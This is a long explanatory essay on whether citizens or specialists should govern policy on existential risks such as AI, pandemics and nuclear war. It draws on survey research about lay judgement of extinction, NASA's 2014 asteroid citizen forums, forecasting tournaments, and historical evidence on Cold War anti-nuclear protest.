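Cremer and Kemp's call for more democracy in the study of existential risk drew objections from several people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money. One critic expected that a global citizens' assembly in control of funding would sharply cut spending on risks from AI, engineered viruses and nuclear war. Another, who was otherwise fairly sympathetic to Cremer and Kemp, thought that collective control of funding would rule out long shots, where most grants achieve little and a few achieve a great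 deal. Critics also argued that independent central banks seem to produce better results because voters do not control them directly.

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* cites a 2025 poll that gives some support to the prediction that spending would fall. Existential risk came last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group. But an assembly's members would hear evidence before deciding, and nobody in the exchange had evidence about what they would decide after hearing it. As one defender of the paper pointed out, a fall in spending would be a mistake only if the existing budget was right, and Cremer and Kemp had questioned whether it was. The assemblies they proposed would also work alongside experts, as climate assemblies do.

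A practical difficulty is deciding who would vote. *The EA community does not own its donors' money* includes a discussion of this problem for charitable funds. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder behind Open Philanthropy, said there that he had asked a former business partner who favours choosing decision-makers by lot. The partner thought only two electorates would work well, the residents of a place or the population of the world. Every other electorate Moskovitz had considered could, in his view, be taken over by people who joined to get control of the money.

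Private donors don't need a public vote to fund a book or a research post. The argument from neglected causes supports letting them start a field, but not letting them set policy for everyone. A donor who discovers a real danger has earned a hearing, but isn't entitled to decide what everyone else must give up to avoid it.

The line between privately discovering a risk and imposing it on others can blur. According to Transformer, Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence*, which warned of extinction by AI, helped motivate the founding of OpenAI, a company that critics say now imposes that risk on everyone. The AI researcher Daniel Filan compared this to people terrified of climate change founding the three biggest oil companies.

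### Backlash

Some specialists fear that public attention would damage good policy even if the public agreed with them. In *Seductive Salience*, Leicht predicts that once AI ranks high among voters' concerns, AI policy will depend more on the state of the economy and anger at large companies than on the merits of any proposal. He expects politicians to choose measures that suit their existing message. His example is a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, which he considers too imprecise to make AI safer.

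Leicht would therefore keep treaties and rules for the most advanced models away from public attention for now. He admits that the democratic objection to this worries him greatly, but he answers that elected officials are entitled to attempt a solution during their term, after which voters can judge the results. He also accepts that some policies, such as large-scale redistribution to people who lose their jobs, will never pass without public pressure.

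Amodei thinks a backlash has already happened. In his account, some of the least sensible voices dominated the discussion of AI risk in 2023 and 2024, using quasi-religious language and calling for extreme action. The issue became polarised, and by 2025 politicians were more interested in the opportunities of AI than in its risks. The change he describes is plausible, but its cause is less certain, because the United States also elected a new president in that period and AI companies had their own reasons to promote the opportunities.

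In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws from a larger bill. Leicht attributes the moratorium's defeat to popular opposition, which reached senators through figures such as Steve Bannon, President Trump's former strategist, and the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn. Opponents included musicians in Nashville and people who expected AI to end humanity.

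Public attention does not always make AI a partisan issue. Republicans did not rally behind a measure that Ted Cruz, a Republican, had championed. The vote overstates the agreement, since Cruz himself voted to remove the measure once he had lost. Public opinion also wasn't the only influence, because many governors and state attorneys general had objected to losing their own powers. Still, widespread concern about AI crossed party lines in this case.

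The case better supports Leicht's argument that public attention works well for stopping laws and badly for writing them, since the coalition did begin to divide over what should come next. But stopping this law still helped people who wanted regulation, because it left states free to pass their own rules.

Leicht calls the vote one of the few recent victories for AI safety, but he opposes an organised movement funded by the field's donors. He thinks the senators listened because the opposition looked genuine, and that critics could have dismissed a funded campaign as fake. He may be right, but then the public would have influence only while it stayed unorganised. Unorganised opinion rarely lasts, and companies face no similar limit on organising.

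Events in September 2026 fit his prediction of volatility. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that a junior employee who had spent four months at Anthropic had dominated the national conversation with a warning that AI could end humanity. AI companies feared that both parties would rush to slow or stop AI before the election, which would be hasty but not partisan deadlock.

Another fear is that warnings could start an arms race by revealing to rivals how powerful a technology might become. According to Transformer, AI safety researchers kept quiet partly for this reason. Their reasoning fits poorly with what happened. The people Bostrom's book helped to inspire were wealthy insiders, who entered the race while most voters had never heard of it. Einstein's letter to Roosevelt was also a private warning, prompted by fear that Germany would build a bomb first, so fear of a rival can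 evidently start a race without public attention.

Transformer's main argument against keeping quiet is that silence left room for industry lobbyists, populist politicians and radicalised individuals. Alex McCoy, an organiser it interviewed, expects Congress to legislate on AI whatever safety researchers do, and to listen to the groups that turn up. Leicht also expects AI to become a major political issue eventually. If they are right, specialists can delay public attention but will have less say over what the public hears first.

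### Where the two positions part

Much of the disagreement is about facts, and evidence could change a reasonable person's mind on each of these questions:

- Do people judge rare and technical dangers soundly once they have good information? If small probabilities confuse them even then, the case for specialists is stronger.
- Can voters tell when specialists have failed? Delegation works badly if they can't, however able the specialists are.
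- Does public pressure change policy? Both sides need it to. Pressure that has no effect can't protect a good policy or spoil one.
- Do governments and companies act on what they hear in consultations? If they seldom do, Himmelreich's complaint about wasted resources is hard to answer, though campaigners might conclude that they should protest instead.

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of objection to rule by those who know most. An instrumental objection is that such rule has worse results, for example because it increases inequality, while a non-instrumental objection is that imposing values on people is wrong whatever the results. Christiano's argument from equality is non-instrumental, and Benedict makes a similar one in *Nuclear weapons are not only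 a threat to our survival* (Foreign Policy In Focus).

Suppose an unelected panel of experts could halve the risk of nuclear war. Someone who cares only about results should let the panel rule, but a person whose objection to expert rule doesn't depend on results could fully accept the experts' analysis and still refuse, or insist that the public first agree to hand over its power.

Evidence also can't settle whether the public should include the foreigners whom a nuclear war would harm, as van Buuren thinks it should. Many people would probably give up some control in return for enough safety. A survey could measure how much control they would give up, but it couldn't show that this was the right amount.

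## Can non-specialists judge rare and extreme dangers?

Psychologists have described several habits of mind that could lead ordinary people to misjudge rare dangers, even when they have good information.

Neglect of probability means reacting to how bad an outcome would be while largely ignoring how likely it is. Someone who does this might pay almost as much to remove a one in a million chance of death as a one in a thousand chance. The availability heuristic, a term from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, means judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. It could make people too afraid of terrorism, which is often in the news, and not afraid enough of a disaster that has never happened. Numbness to large death tolls means that concern doesn't grow in proportion to the number of victims, so a billion deaths may feel much the same as a million.

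Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, tested whether numbness affects people's priorities. They asked 1,000 Americans how likely human extinction this century would have to be before reducing the risk should be the highest priority of governments and society. The median answer in one group was 20%. That is a high threshold, since with eight billion people alive, a 20% chance of extinction means an average loss of 1.6 billion lives. The other group first answered the same question about a risk to everyone in a city of one million, and their median answer for extinction was 9.5%.

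A reminder of scale roughly halved the threshold, as one would expect if people had been numb to the numbers, but it didn't change what they wanted done. Both groups then weighed preventing extinction against healthcare, education, law and order, transport and homelessness, from −3 to +3, with positive scores favouring work on extinction. The average was 0.54 without the reminder and 0.64 with it, a gap small enough to be chance. If numbness were the main reason people didn't give preventing extinction a higher priority, the reminder should have raised the score.

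### What Americans know about deadly risks

In *Priorities for Preventive Action*, the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman doubted that misjudging the dangers explains why voters care so much about terrorism and so little about far deadlier problems. Most people gain nothing from knowing who the Speaker of the House is, but they have to decide what to eat, how to travel and where to live. They also see what their neighbours die of. He therefore expected them to know more about deadly risks than about most political facts.

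Friedman surveyed 3,000 Americans about 100 life-threatening risks. These included all 69 that had killed at least 1,000 Americans in 2015, along with possible catastrophes such as nuclear war, an asteroid collision and AI. Respondents compared two randomly chosen risks at a time. They had to pick one, whereas a rating scale would have let them call every risk a top priority. Each person answered four of nine questions, making 15 comparisons for each. The questions included which risk had killed more Americans in the past year, which was more unfair to the people it harmed, which the federal government had more responsibility to reduce, and which it should spend more on. Friedman then ranked the risks by how often respondents chose them.

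Respondents picked the deadlier of two risks 72% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Across the 100 risks, the correlation between perceived and actual mortality was 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Accuracy was not clearly related to political party or having a college degree.

They gave this knowledge surprisingly little weight when choosing where the money should go. Perceived harm on its own accounted for about a third of the variation in spending priorities, while judgements about fairness and government responsibility together accounted for 83%. The pattern held among both Republicans and Democrats.

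Terrorism is the clearest case. It ranked third in spending priority, behind only cancer and heart disease, but 51st in perceived deaths, about level with bicycle accidents and tornadoes. Respondents thought only child abuse was more unfair to its victims, and only nuclear war gave the government a greater duty to protect people. The availability heuristic still had a small effect. Terrorism kills about as many Americans as lightning does, so its true rank on deaths must have been 70th or lower. But that error is too small to explain why terrorism ranked third in spending priority.

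Nuclear war ranked first for government responsibility but 21st for spending. Friedman sees no contradiction, because someone can believe both that the government has a special duty to maintain nuclear defences and that its arsenal costs too much.

These results weaken the charge that the public sets bad priorities out of ignorance. A voter who puts terrorism above diabetes may know that diabetes kills more, and has a reason for the ranking that a specialist in mortality statistics is no better placed to judge. The results should also worry people who campaign on AI, pandemics and climate change. Friedman points out that efforts to raise awareness of these dangers usually assume that people would rank them higher if they understood the possible damage. If people rank risks mainly by fairness and responsibility, citing more deaths may do little to change their priorities. Campaigners might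 persuade more people by arguing that the victims had no say in the danger, or that only a government can prevent it, though that would need testing.

Friedman's evidence is correlational, so people may have picked their priorities first and found the moral reasons afterwards. But an experiment by Coleman and colleagues is consistent with his survey. They gave some of 568 Americans 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value, which means multiplying the size of a harm by its probability. Most learned the method, since 85% got at least two of three practice problems right. The training made no difference to the priority they gave to extinction (−0.69 on average, against −0.68 without it). It did lower their median estimate of the chance of extinction this century from 12% to 5%, so a campaigner who taught people to think carefully about probability might leave them less alarmed. They may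 also have learned the method without seeing how to apply it to extinction.

Friedman's reassuring result mostly concerns dangers with a record of deaths. People can learn from obituaries that cancer kills more people than drowning, but they have no such record for human extinction. Respondents ranked nuclear war 98th for deaths in the past year, which was about right, but this shows only that they knew no nuclear war had happened.

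Friedman also asked respondents which risks could do more harm to Americans in a particularly disastrous year. Their answers to this question look much worse. Nuclear war came fifth, one place behind drunk driving. An asteroid collision came 85th, three places above bicycle accidents, and AI came 97th. Perhaps respondents ranked dangers lower if they thought them very unlikely, though the question was about a disastrous year. Their view of AI may also have changed, since the survey was run before ChatGPT existed. Still, these answers are poor evidence that the public can judge unprecedented dangers.

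### Judging human extinction

Most people think human extinction would be bad, but they may not share the philosophers' view of why. The philosopher Derek Parfit proposed a thought experiment that separates two reasons, and Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, turned it into a survey. They asked people to compare three outcomes:

- **A:** there is no catastrophe.
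- **B:** a catastrophe immediately kills 80% of the world's population.
- **C:** a catastrophe immediately kills everyone.

Parfit compared three outcomes: no catastrophe (A), a catastrophe that kills most people (B), and one that kills everyone (C). Nearly everyone agrees that A is best and C is worst, but it is less obvious whether the step from A to B is worse than the step from B to C. People who care mostly about the victims should choose the step from A to B, because it involves far more deaths. Parfit chose the step from B to C, because only extinction also prevents all future generations from existing. Schubert and colleagues describe people who agree with him as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

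Researchers put the question to 1,251 people in Britain and 855 in the United States, giving different groups different versions. The table shows what share of those who ranked A best and C worst found extinction uniquely bad.

| Version of the question | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 23% | 19% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% |
| The catastrophe makes people sterile instead of killing them | 47% | 29% |
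| A reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Humanity, if it survives, has a long and nearly perfect future | 77% | 67% |

The zebra and sterility versions were meant to make the immediate suffering less prominent, and more people then thought about the loss of the species. In the American sample, though, the effect of the sterility version was small enough that it could have been due to chance. Reminding people only that humanity could recover from B and have a long future, but would have no future after C, doubled the share who agreed with Parfit.

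The unprompted majority answered correctly if one counts deaths: with eight billion people alive, B kills 6.4 billion and C kills a further 1.6 billion. Someone who counts future people has a different moral view, of a kind that Cremer and Kemp say most of the public doesn't share. Schubert and colleagues found a different pattern among people who already considered existential risk the most important cause. Of the 28 who gave the expected ranking and had no prompt, 24 found extinction uniquely bad.

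Schubert and colleagues suggest that people who reflected more carefully might come round to Parfit's view, because they found that people who did better on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to hold it. That is plausible, but their main experiments only encouraged people towards that view. They didn't ask anyone to imagine a long future full of war and misery, which might have moved the answers the other way. It is safer to conclude that most people don't have a settled view. If a few sentences can double the percentage of people who give a particular answer, whoever writes the introduction to a poll or the briefing for a citizens' assembly has a great deal of influence over the result.

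The public's estimates of the chance of extinction are close to those of specialists, but this may be largely due to luck and the wording of the questions. Coleman and colleagues found a median estimate for this century of 5% among Americans and 15% among Chinese respondents, a difference that could be due to chance. The median among 80 specialists in an earlier survey was 6%. But lay answers varied enormously, and the American average was about 20%. In an older study that asked when extinction would happen, only 3.1% of participants gave a date within 100 years.

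People also give prevention a higher priority when they are asked about it alone than when they have to rank it against other issues. In one American sample, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority of governments and society. When another American sample ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes.

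### The asteroid forums

Surveys record the opinions people form from whatever they happen to know that day. In November 2014, NASA paid for an exercise that gave people time to learn about a rare danger and discuss it. The organiser was ECAST, a network of universities, science museums and policy groups, which calls its method participatory technology assessment. *Informing NASA's Asteroid Initiative* (Tomblin, Worthington and colleagues, 2015) reports the results.

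The one-day forums brought together 98 people in Phoenix and 88 in Boston. ECAST chose them to reflect the population of their state, paid them $100 each, and limited the number of space enthusiasts and aerospace workers, whose views NASA already knew. Participants received background material a few days beforehand. At the forums, they saw a planetarium show about asteroids. They also watched a short video before each session, then talked at tables of six to eight with a trained facilitator. NASA experts were available to answer technical questions.

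Of the participants, 88% wanted to detect asteroids with telescopes in space rather than with the existing system or a larger network on the ground. They also discussed deflection in ten scenarios that differed in the size of the asteroid, the chance of impact and the time available. In one, an asteroid big enough to destroy the planet had a 10% chance of hitting the Earth in 20 years. Organisers then changed the details, for example by raising the chance to 50%.

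Their choices changed with the details, which suggests that they did not generally neglect probability. A nuclear explosion was the most popular method overall, closely followed by ramming the asteroid with a spacecraft and by civil defence. Yet many participants were reluctant to use nuclear weapons unless a very large impact was highly likely. A few refused even then, on ethical and political grounds, and others would have used them in every scenario. Support for a "gravity tractor", a spacecraft that pulls an asteroid off course, was highest when there were decades to spare, which is sensible because the method takes a long time to work.

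In *How Would You Defend the Planet From Asteroids?* (Farooque and Kessler, 2023), David Gamez, a participant in Phoenix, describes an argument at his table. The others wanted to blow up the asteroid, but he worried about fallout so close to the Earth. They asked whether fallout mattered if the alternative was hundreds of millions of deaths, and he eventually agreed with them.

NASA, which planned to bring material from an asteroid into orbit around the moon, also had to decide whether to capture a whole small asteroid or take a boulder from a larger one. Participants preferred the boulder by about three to one, partly because they thought the technology would be more useful for defending the planet. Support was much higher in Boston (91%) than in Phoenix (62%), so a third city might have given a noticeably different figure. Tomblin and colleagues warn against treating the views of 186 people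 as a measure of American opinion.

The organisers brought the forums forward so that NASA's leaders would have the results before they decided. NASA did choose the boulder, but how much the public influenced that choice is doubtful. Jason Kessler, who ran the NASA programme that funded the forums, says the results were not among the formal criteria, though the leaders asked for a summary. Lindley Johnson, NASA's planetary defence officer, had expected participants to prefer the boulder because he thought it the logical choice. He told Farooque and Kessler that public support wasn't the deciding factor but might have pushed the option over the threshold. He also said it was the only time in his 40 years in government that he had talked directly with the public.

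NASA limited the discussion. When ECAST's social scientists drafted broad questions about the asteroid programme, managers took them as a challenge to the mission, which was already controversial among scientists. The forums therefore discussed how to capture an asteroid but not whether to do it. The asteroid programme ended in 2017, and NASA never repeated the exercise. Other federal agencies have paid for larger forums but haven't used them to make decisions about their programmes.

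The evidence that people deliberated well comes mostly from the people who designed the forums, and no comparison group voted without deliberating. Even so, the participants' choices are impressive. Within a day, they took in probabilities, lead times and side effects on a subject that had ranked near the bottom of Friedman's list. NASA gave them the odds, which was a large advantage. Nobody can estimate the odds of nuclear war or a loss of control over AI with comparable confidence.

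### How specialists compare

Experts on AI disagree widely about its dangers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites a survey in which roughly 40% of respondents put the chance of catastrophic outcomes from AI above 10%. Its own survey found that many AI experts knew little about the basic ideas of AI safety, and that those who knew least were also the least worried. Ignorance may make experts complacent, or people who are already worried may be more likely to read about safety. Either way, being skilled at building AI doesn't make someone a specialist in whether it will cause a catastrophe.

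Specialists can also reason badly about small probabilities. The worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on recent arguments about AI, criticizes well-qualified commentators for overlooking this principle when they dismiss a risk merely because it seems improbable.

Researchers cannot yet score predictions of extinction, but they can check what the same people predicted about nearer events. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on long-term risks, including AI and nuclear war, with 169 participants. Some were experts in the relevant fields, and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions on many subjects. The superforecasters thought catastrophes much less likely than the experts did.

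By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall. Expert knowledge therefore brought no clear advantage, at least over outsiders who were unusually good at forecasting. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. Language models scored considerably higher than either group expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

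*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a similar result from an earlier experiment by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who collected forecasts of AI test scores between 2021 and 2023. AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress, and some results were far beyond what they had thought likely. Machine learning researchers improved in the second year, while superforecasters continued to underestimate progress. The crowd on Metaculus, a forecasting website open to anyone, was among the best calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities matched how often events happened. However, people who choose to use a forecasting site are not typical of the public.

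According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the median public forecaster once ranked second on ForecastBench, a ranking of forecasting skill, behind only the superforecasters. By October 2025 it had fallen to 22nd because AI models had overtaken it. This raises the question of whether a government that wants the most accurate short-term forecast should ask people at all.

We can't tell from these scores who is right about extinction. Someone may predict test results badly and still be right that AI will stay under control. There is even less evidence to judge forecasts of nuclear war. If the true risk were 2% a year, the chance of getting through 80 years without one would be about one in five, so the absence of nuclear war since 1945 doesn't rule out a risk that high. If the risk were 0.1% a year, the chance would be over nine in ten. The record makes the lower figure more believable but is far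 from settling the question, and another decade of studying warheads wouldn't settle it either.

Specialists still know far more about technical questions. The participants in Phoenix and Boston could not have worked out on their own how long a gravity tractor needs to deflect an asteroid, and an assembly on AI would need similar help. But specialists' estimates of the danger from AI differ widely, and the assembly would have to decide how cautious to be without knowing which estimate is right. A minister relying on the same specialists would face much the same problem.

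## Did Cold War protest change nuclear policy?

Cold War protest is the best-documented test of whether public pressure can change policy on a catastrophic risk. Millions of people took part, and historians can now read what American officials wrote about them in private. According to the Wilson Center's *Confronting the Bomb*, the historian Lawrence Wittner considers public opinion the critical factor in governments' decisions since 1945 to limit or give up nuclear weapons. Other historians and some of the officials involved consider it less important.

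### The test ban and the Freeze

In the late 1950s people protested mainly against hydrogen bomb tests in the atmosphere, which spread radioactive fallout. The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) recruited well-known Americans, and the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament marched in Britain. President Eisenhower agreed to test-ban talks in 1958 and suspended American tests that autumn. In 1963 President Kennedy signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which allowed only underground tests.

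A larger wave of protest began around 1980. In December 1979, NATO had decided to station new American Pershing II and cruise missiles in Western Europe while offering the Soviet Union talks on limiting such weapons. Hundreds of thousands of people marched against the missiles in European capitals in the autumn of 1981. In the United States, the arms control researcher Randall Forsberg called in April 1980 for a nuclear freeze, in which both superpowers would stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With* describes the freeze's first electoral test, a referendum in western Massachusetts in November 1980. The freeze won in 30 of the 33 communities there that voted for Ronald Reagan.

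Reagan's arms build-up, and his officials' talk of fighting and winning a nuclear war, gave the nuclear freeze campaign a national following. In a *Newsweek* poll in March 1982, 60% favoured a freeze, although 43% hadn't heard of the movement. On 12 June nearly a million people rallied for a freeze in New York's Central Park. That autumn the freeze won referendums in eight of the nine states that held them, including California, where it passed by 52% to 48%.

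Opponents said a freeze would reward the Soviet Union for its build-up. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, claimed that the Soviets had a definite lead in nuclear forces and that a freeze would be very hard to verify. Paul Nitze, who led the American side in the talks on European missiles, denied that there had been an arms race in the 1960s and 1970s. According to the biographical chapter *A Walk in the Woods, 1981–1984*, he thought only Moscow had been racing.

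The protesters didn't get what they asked for, though they may have changed policy in other ways. In May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a non-binding freeze resolution, and a week later Congress authorised money for the MX, a new missile with ten warheads. The Senate rejected the freeze in November, the same month the first Pershing missiles arrived in West Germany.

### Knopf's four mechanisms

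The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf had helped organise Freeze protests as a student and wanted to know whether they had made a difference. In his dissertation, *Domestic politics, citizen activism, and U. S. nuclear arms control policy*, he identified four ways a citizens' movement can influence arms control.

A movement can make politicians fear for their seats. The Freeze is the clearest case, because it gave members of Congress and the White House a reason to show voters, before the 1982 and 1984 elections, that they were doing something about nuclear war.

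Protest can also break the consensus behind a president's policy or change the winning coalition in Congress. A blog post from 2010, *Book review- Domestic Society and International Cooperation by Jeffrey W. Knopf*, summarises Knopf's account of President Nixon. Nixon already accepted the idea of arms talks but wanted to delay them to gain leverage over Moscow on other matters. Opposition in Congress and leaks from officials pushed him to stop delaying, and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in November 1969. The reviewer thinks Knopf exaggerates the role of activists, since there was no mass movement against nuclear weapons at the time.

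Officials who already want a change can use a movement's ideas to argue for it inside the government. According to the same review, this was the most direct influence on Eisenhower. The armed services and weapons laboratories resisted a test ban, and its supporters in the administration used arguments that the protests had made prominent.

Finally, a foreign government can bypass a movement's own government and appeal to the movement directly. In March 1958 the Soviet Union finished a series of tests and then announced that it would stop testing. Eisenhower had to explain to people worried about fallout why the United States was still testing. Soviet leaders also praised the Freeze in the early 1980s but offered little that would have helped it.

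### The statistical evidence

Case studies can mislead if a researcher picks the cases where protest seems to have worked, so Knopf (1998), in *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation*, added a statistical test. He tested whether protest affected American willingness to enter strategic arms talks during the Cold War, not whether it affected the talks' success or the number of weapons each side had. Using multivariate analysis, which estimates the effect of one factor while accounting for others, he found that protest against nuclear weapons was a significant source of American decisions to seek talks.

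In his book of the same year, Knopf allowed for the military balance, relations with Moscow and the American economy. These are sensible choices, since a recession, for example, can turn voters against a government and also make weapons harder to afford.

The Cold War provides few cases to compare. American presidents entered perhaps half a dozen serious sets of nuclear arms talks in 45 years, and protest came in two or three waves. Dating one decision a year earlier could therefore noticeably change the result. Statistical significance also shows only that a pattern is unlikely to be due to chance, so protest could have had a real but small effect.

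It is also hard to tell whether protest caused changes in policy. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025) observes that rising nuclear tension has often led to protest in democracies, but the same tension may also convince leaders that they need to talk.

*Nuclear Weapons, Protest, and American Political Parties, 1944-2020* (Heaney, 2024) compares the number of *New York Times* articles about anti-nuclear protest with what the two main parties said about nuclear weapons in their election platforms, to see whether protesters and parties influenced each other. The results suggest that the Democrats responded to protest, while protesters responded to the Republicans. This fits the 1980s, when Reagan's policies were the main cause of protest. But the study is a draft and covers only 20 platforms for each party. Heaney classified all of the text himself, with no second reader to check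 it, and his search terms would also pick up protests against nuclear power stations.

### What the White House wrote in private

Maar found many private memos about the freeze in Reagan's presidential library. In April 1982 a White House aide, Red Cavaney, warned that the freeze was likely to dominate public debate "at the expense of virtually everything other than jobs". The national security adviser, William Clark, wrote that it might be the administration's most important national security challenge and opportunity. By the end of May the White House had a group of officials working against the freeze. Another aide, James Cicconi, recommended adopting "freeze language", arguing that the administration could not otherwise win over a significant part of the movement.

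The White House was particularly worried about Catholic voters. Reagan had won them by one percentage point in 1980, and the Catholic bishops were drafting their public letter on nuclear war. An anonymous memo circulated in December 1982 proposed using the issue of abortion to divide the bishops, and warned of deeper losses among Catholics in 1984 if Reagan did nothing. Peterson (*Peace Through Strength or Strength Through Peace?*, 2011) also found that the White House used abortion and school prayer to separate religious supporters of the freeze from secular ones.

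Maar's documents leave little doubt that officials took the movement seriously. They are weaker evidence that the movement changed nuclear policy, because most of the responses he describes were publicity. Officials wrote newspaper articles, telephoned the governor of Wisconsin before that state's referendum and sent speakers to campaign against it. Peterson concludes that Reagan saw the Freeze as a domestic political obstacle, not as an influence on his foreign policy.

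The recession makes it harder to judge how much electoral pressure the Freeze movement created. Unemployment rose from 7.2% in December 1980 to 10.8% two years later, and Reagan's approval rating fell from 60% in mid-1981 to 35% in January 1983. Peterson suggests that people who were losing social programmes turned against higher military spending and supported the Freeze. The recession may therefore explain part of the movement's strength in 1982, and Republicans would probably have lost seats that November even without the movement.

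Maar connects the Freeze to one major policy change, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a plan to shoot down incoming missiles. In July 1982 the physicist Edward Teller wrote to Reagan that such technology would be "a uniquely effective reply" to the freeze's supporters. Reagan announced SDI in March 1983, while the House was debating the freeze. Teller's letter doesn't prove that Reagan acted to counter the movement, and Reagan also liked the idea of a shield for its own sake. But if Maar is right, protest helped to produce an expensive new military programme that the marchers didn't want.

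Stan Riveles, a retired American arms control negotiator, said at the Wilson Center that he and his colleagues had responded to the movement every day, but that he didn't recognise the "beleaguered, apprehensive officials" of Wittner's book. As he remembered it, both sides were competing for public opinion, and officials had plenty of freedom to act.

### The zero option

The best evidence that protest affected a negotiating position comes from 1981. Wittner, in *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement on the Administration*, describes how West European leaders, facing growing protests at home, pressed Reagan to open talks on the missiles NATO planned to deploy. The defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, was fed up with European "moaning and groaning". The secretary of state, Alexander Haig, wanted talks to keep the allies content. Reagan agreed to them in May, after a visit from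 the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt.

The administration then chose to propose the zero option, under which the United States would cancel its new missiles if the Soviet Union gave up all its missiles of that type. Haig objected that this was "not negotiable". Richard Perle, the Pentagon official who championed it, did not see that as a drawback. Thomas Graham, an official at the US arms control agency, later called it "a formula for stalemate", meant to make the talks fail so that deployment could go ahead. The presidential directive that set out the policy contained no fallback position.

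Reagan announced the offer on 18 November 1981, at an hour chosen to reach Europeans. He recalled that it "sprang out of the realities of nuclear politics in Western Europe", where thousands were protesting. That evening a State Department official, Richard Burt, told the British activist Mary Kaldor with a chuckle that the idea had come from her movement's banners.

Burt may have been joking, and memoirs are not always reliable, but several people who took part in the decision, including the president, gave protest as a reason for it. Riveles agreed that the proposal was a ploy to win over public opinion, but he saw this as evidence that the government was manipulating the public.

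European protesters deserve more credit than the Freeze, which didn't become a mass movement in the United States until 1982. They also influenced Washington through allied governments that it couldn't ignore. The protests help explain why a reluctant administration, in its first year, kept NATO's 1979 promise to hold talks, and why it made an offer that sounded so sweeping. They can't explain why NATO wanted to negotiate in the first place, because it made that promise before the largest marches.

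### Rival accounts of Reagan's change

Reagan's speeches about the Soviet Union became noticeably milder in January 1984. He had called it an evil empire in March 1983. Now he imagined a Soviet couple, Ivan and Anya, sheltering from the rain with an American couple, Jim and Sally, and talking about their children. In December 1987 he and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished the missiles that had caused the protests in Europe. Several explanations for this change give protest little or no role.

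Some recent biographers emphasise Reagan's own hatred of nuclear weapons. In 1945, when he was an actor, he belonged to a group that wanted to abolish them, and Peterson thinks he never gave up that hope. Maar replies that these biographers neglect domestic politics and exaggerate Reagan's part in making nuclear policy.

Others credit Gorbachev, who came to power in March 1985. Still others think Reagan postponed serious talks until his build-up had improved the American position, and then got better terms. Reagan said something close to this in the January 1984 speech, when he told Americans that their country was in its "strongest position in years".

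These accounts lead to different expectations about timing.

| Account | Zero option, November 1981 | Milder tone, January 1984 | INF Treaty, December 1987 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protest | An offer while European protests were growing | A milder tone in 1982, at the height of the Freeze, or just before the 1984 election | A treaty by about 1983, while the movements were strong |
| Reagan's own views | A sincere offer soon after he took office | No change, unless something made the danger more vivid | A treaty as soon as a Soviet leader would accept one |
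| Gorbachev's arrival | No prediction | No prediction | A treaty after March 1985 |
| Bargaining from strength | No serious offer before the build-up | A milder tone once the new weapons were arriving | A treaty after NATO had deployed missiles to trade away |

The zero option fits well with the view that protest changed policy. It also fits with bargaining from strength, since the officials who designed the offer expected Moscow to refuse it. But a government that only wanted to wait didn't need to make an offer, and the protests explain why it felt obliged to make one.

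Bargaining from strength explains the shift in January 1984 better than protest does. The first Pershing missiles had just arrived, and the Freeze had been losing support since the announcement of SDI and the Soviet shooting down of a Korean airliner in September 1983. Reagan had also given his harshest speech only nine months after the Central Park rally. However, an election was coming, and voters' fear of war was one of his few weaknesses. Gorbachev cannot have caused the shift, because he did not take power for another 14 months.

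Reagan's administration opened the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START) in June 1982, when most of its new weapons were years from completion, so American military strength doesn't explain why the talks began that early. Knopf (2018), in *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War*, attributes the timing to the Freeze. He writes that the administration had planned to finish modernising its arsenal first, but agreed under pressure to negotiate with the Soviets sooner. Critics doubted the administration's sincerity because its first proposal demanded deep cuts in land-based missiles, where the Soviets were ahead, and the journalist Strobe Talbott suggested that it was stalling.

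The 1987 INF Treaty is hard to explain without Gorbachev's arrival. The Soviet delegation had walked out of the missile talks in November 1983, and Gorbachev insisted until February 1987 that any deal must also restrict SDI. Once he dropped that condition, the two sides signed within ten months. If protest alone had produced the treaty, we would expect it to have come about four years earlier.

Some of the rival explanations are partly connected to protest. In *Unarmed Forces*, Evangelista used Russian archives and interviews to argue that international groups of scientists and doctors influenced Soviet arms control policy from Khrushchev's time to Gorbachev's. Knopf thinks the Freeze may have brought out Reagan's latent dislike of nuclear weapons.

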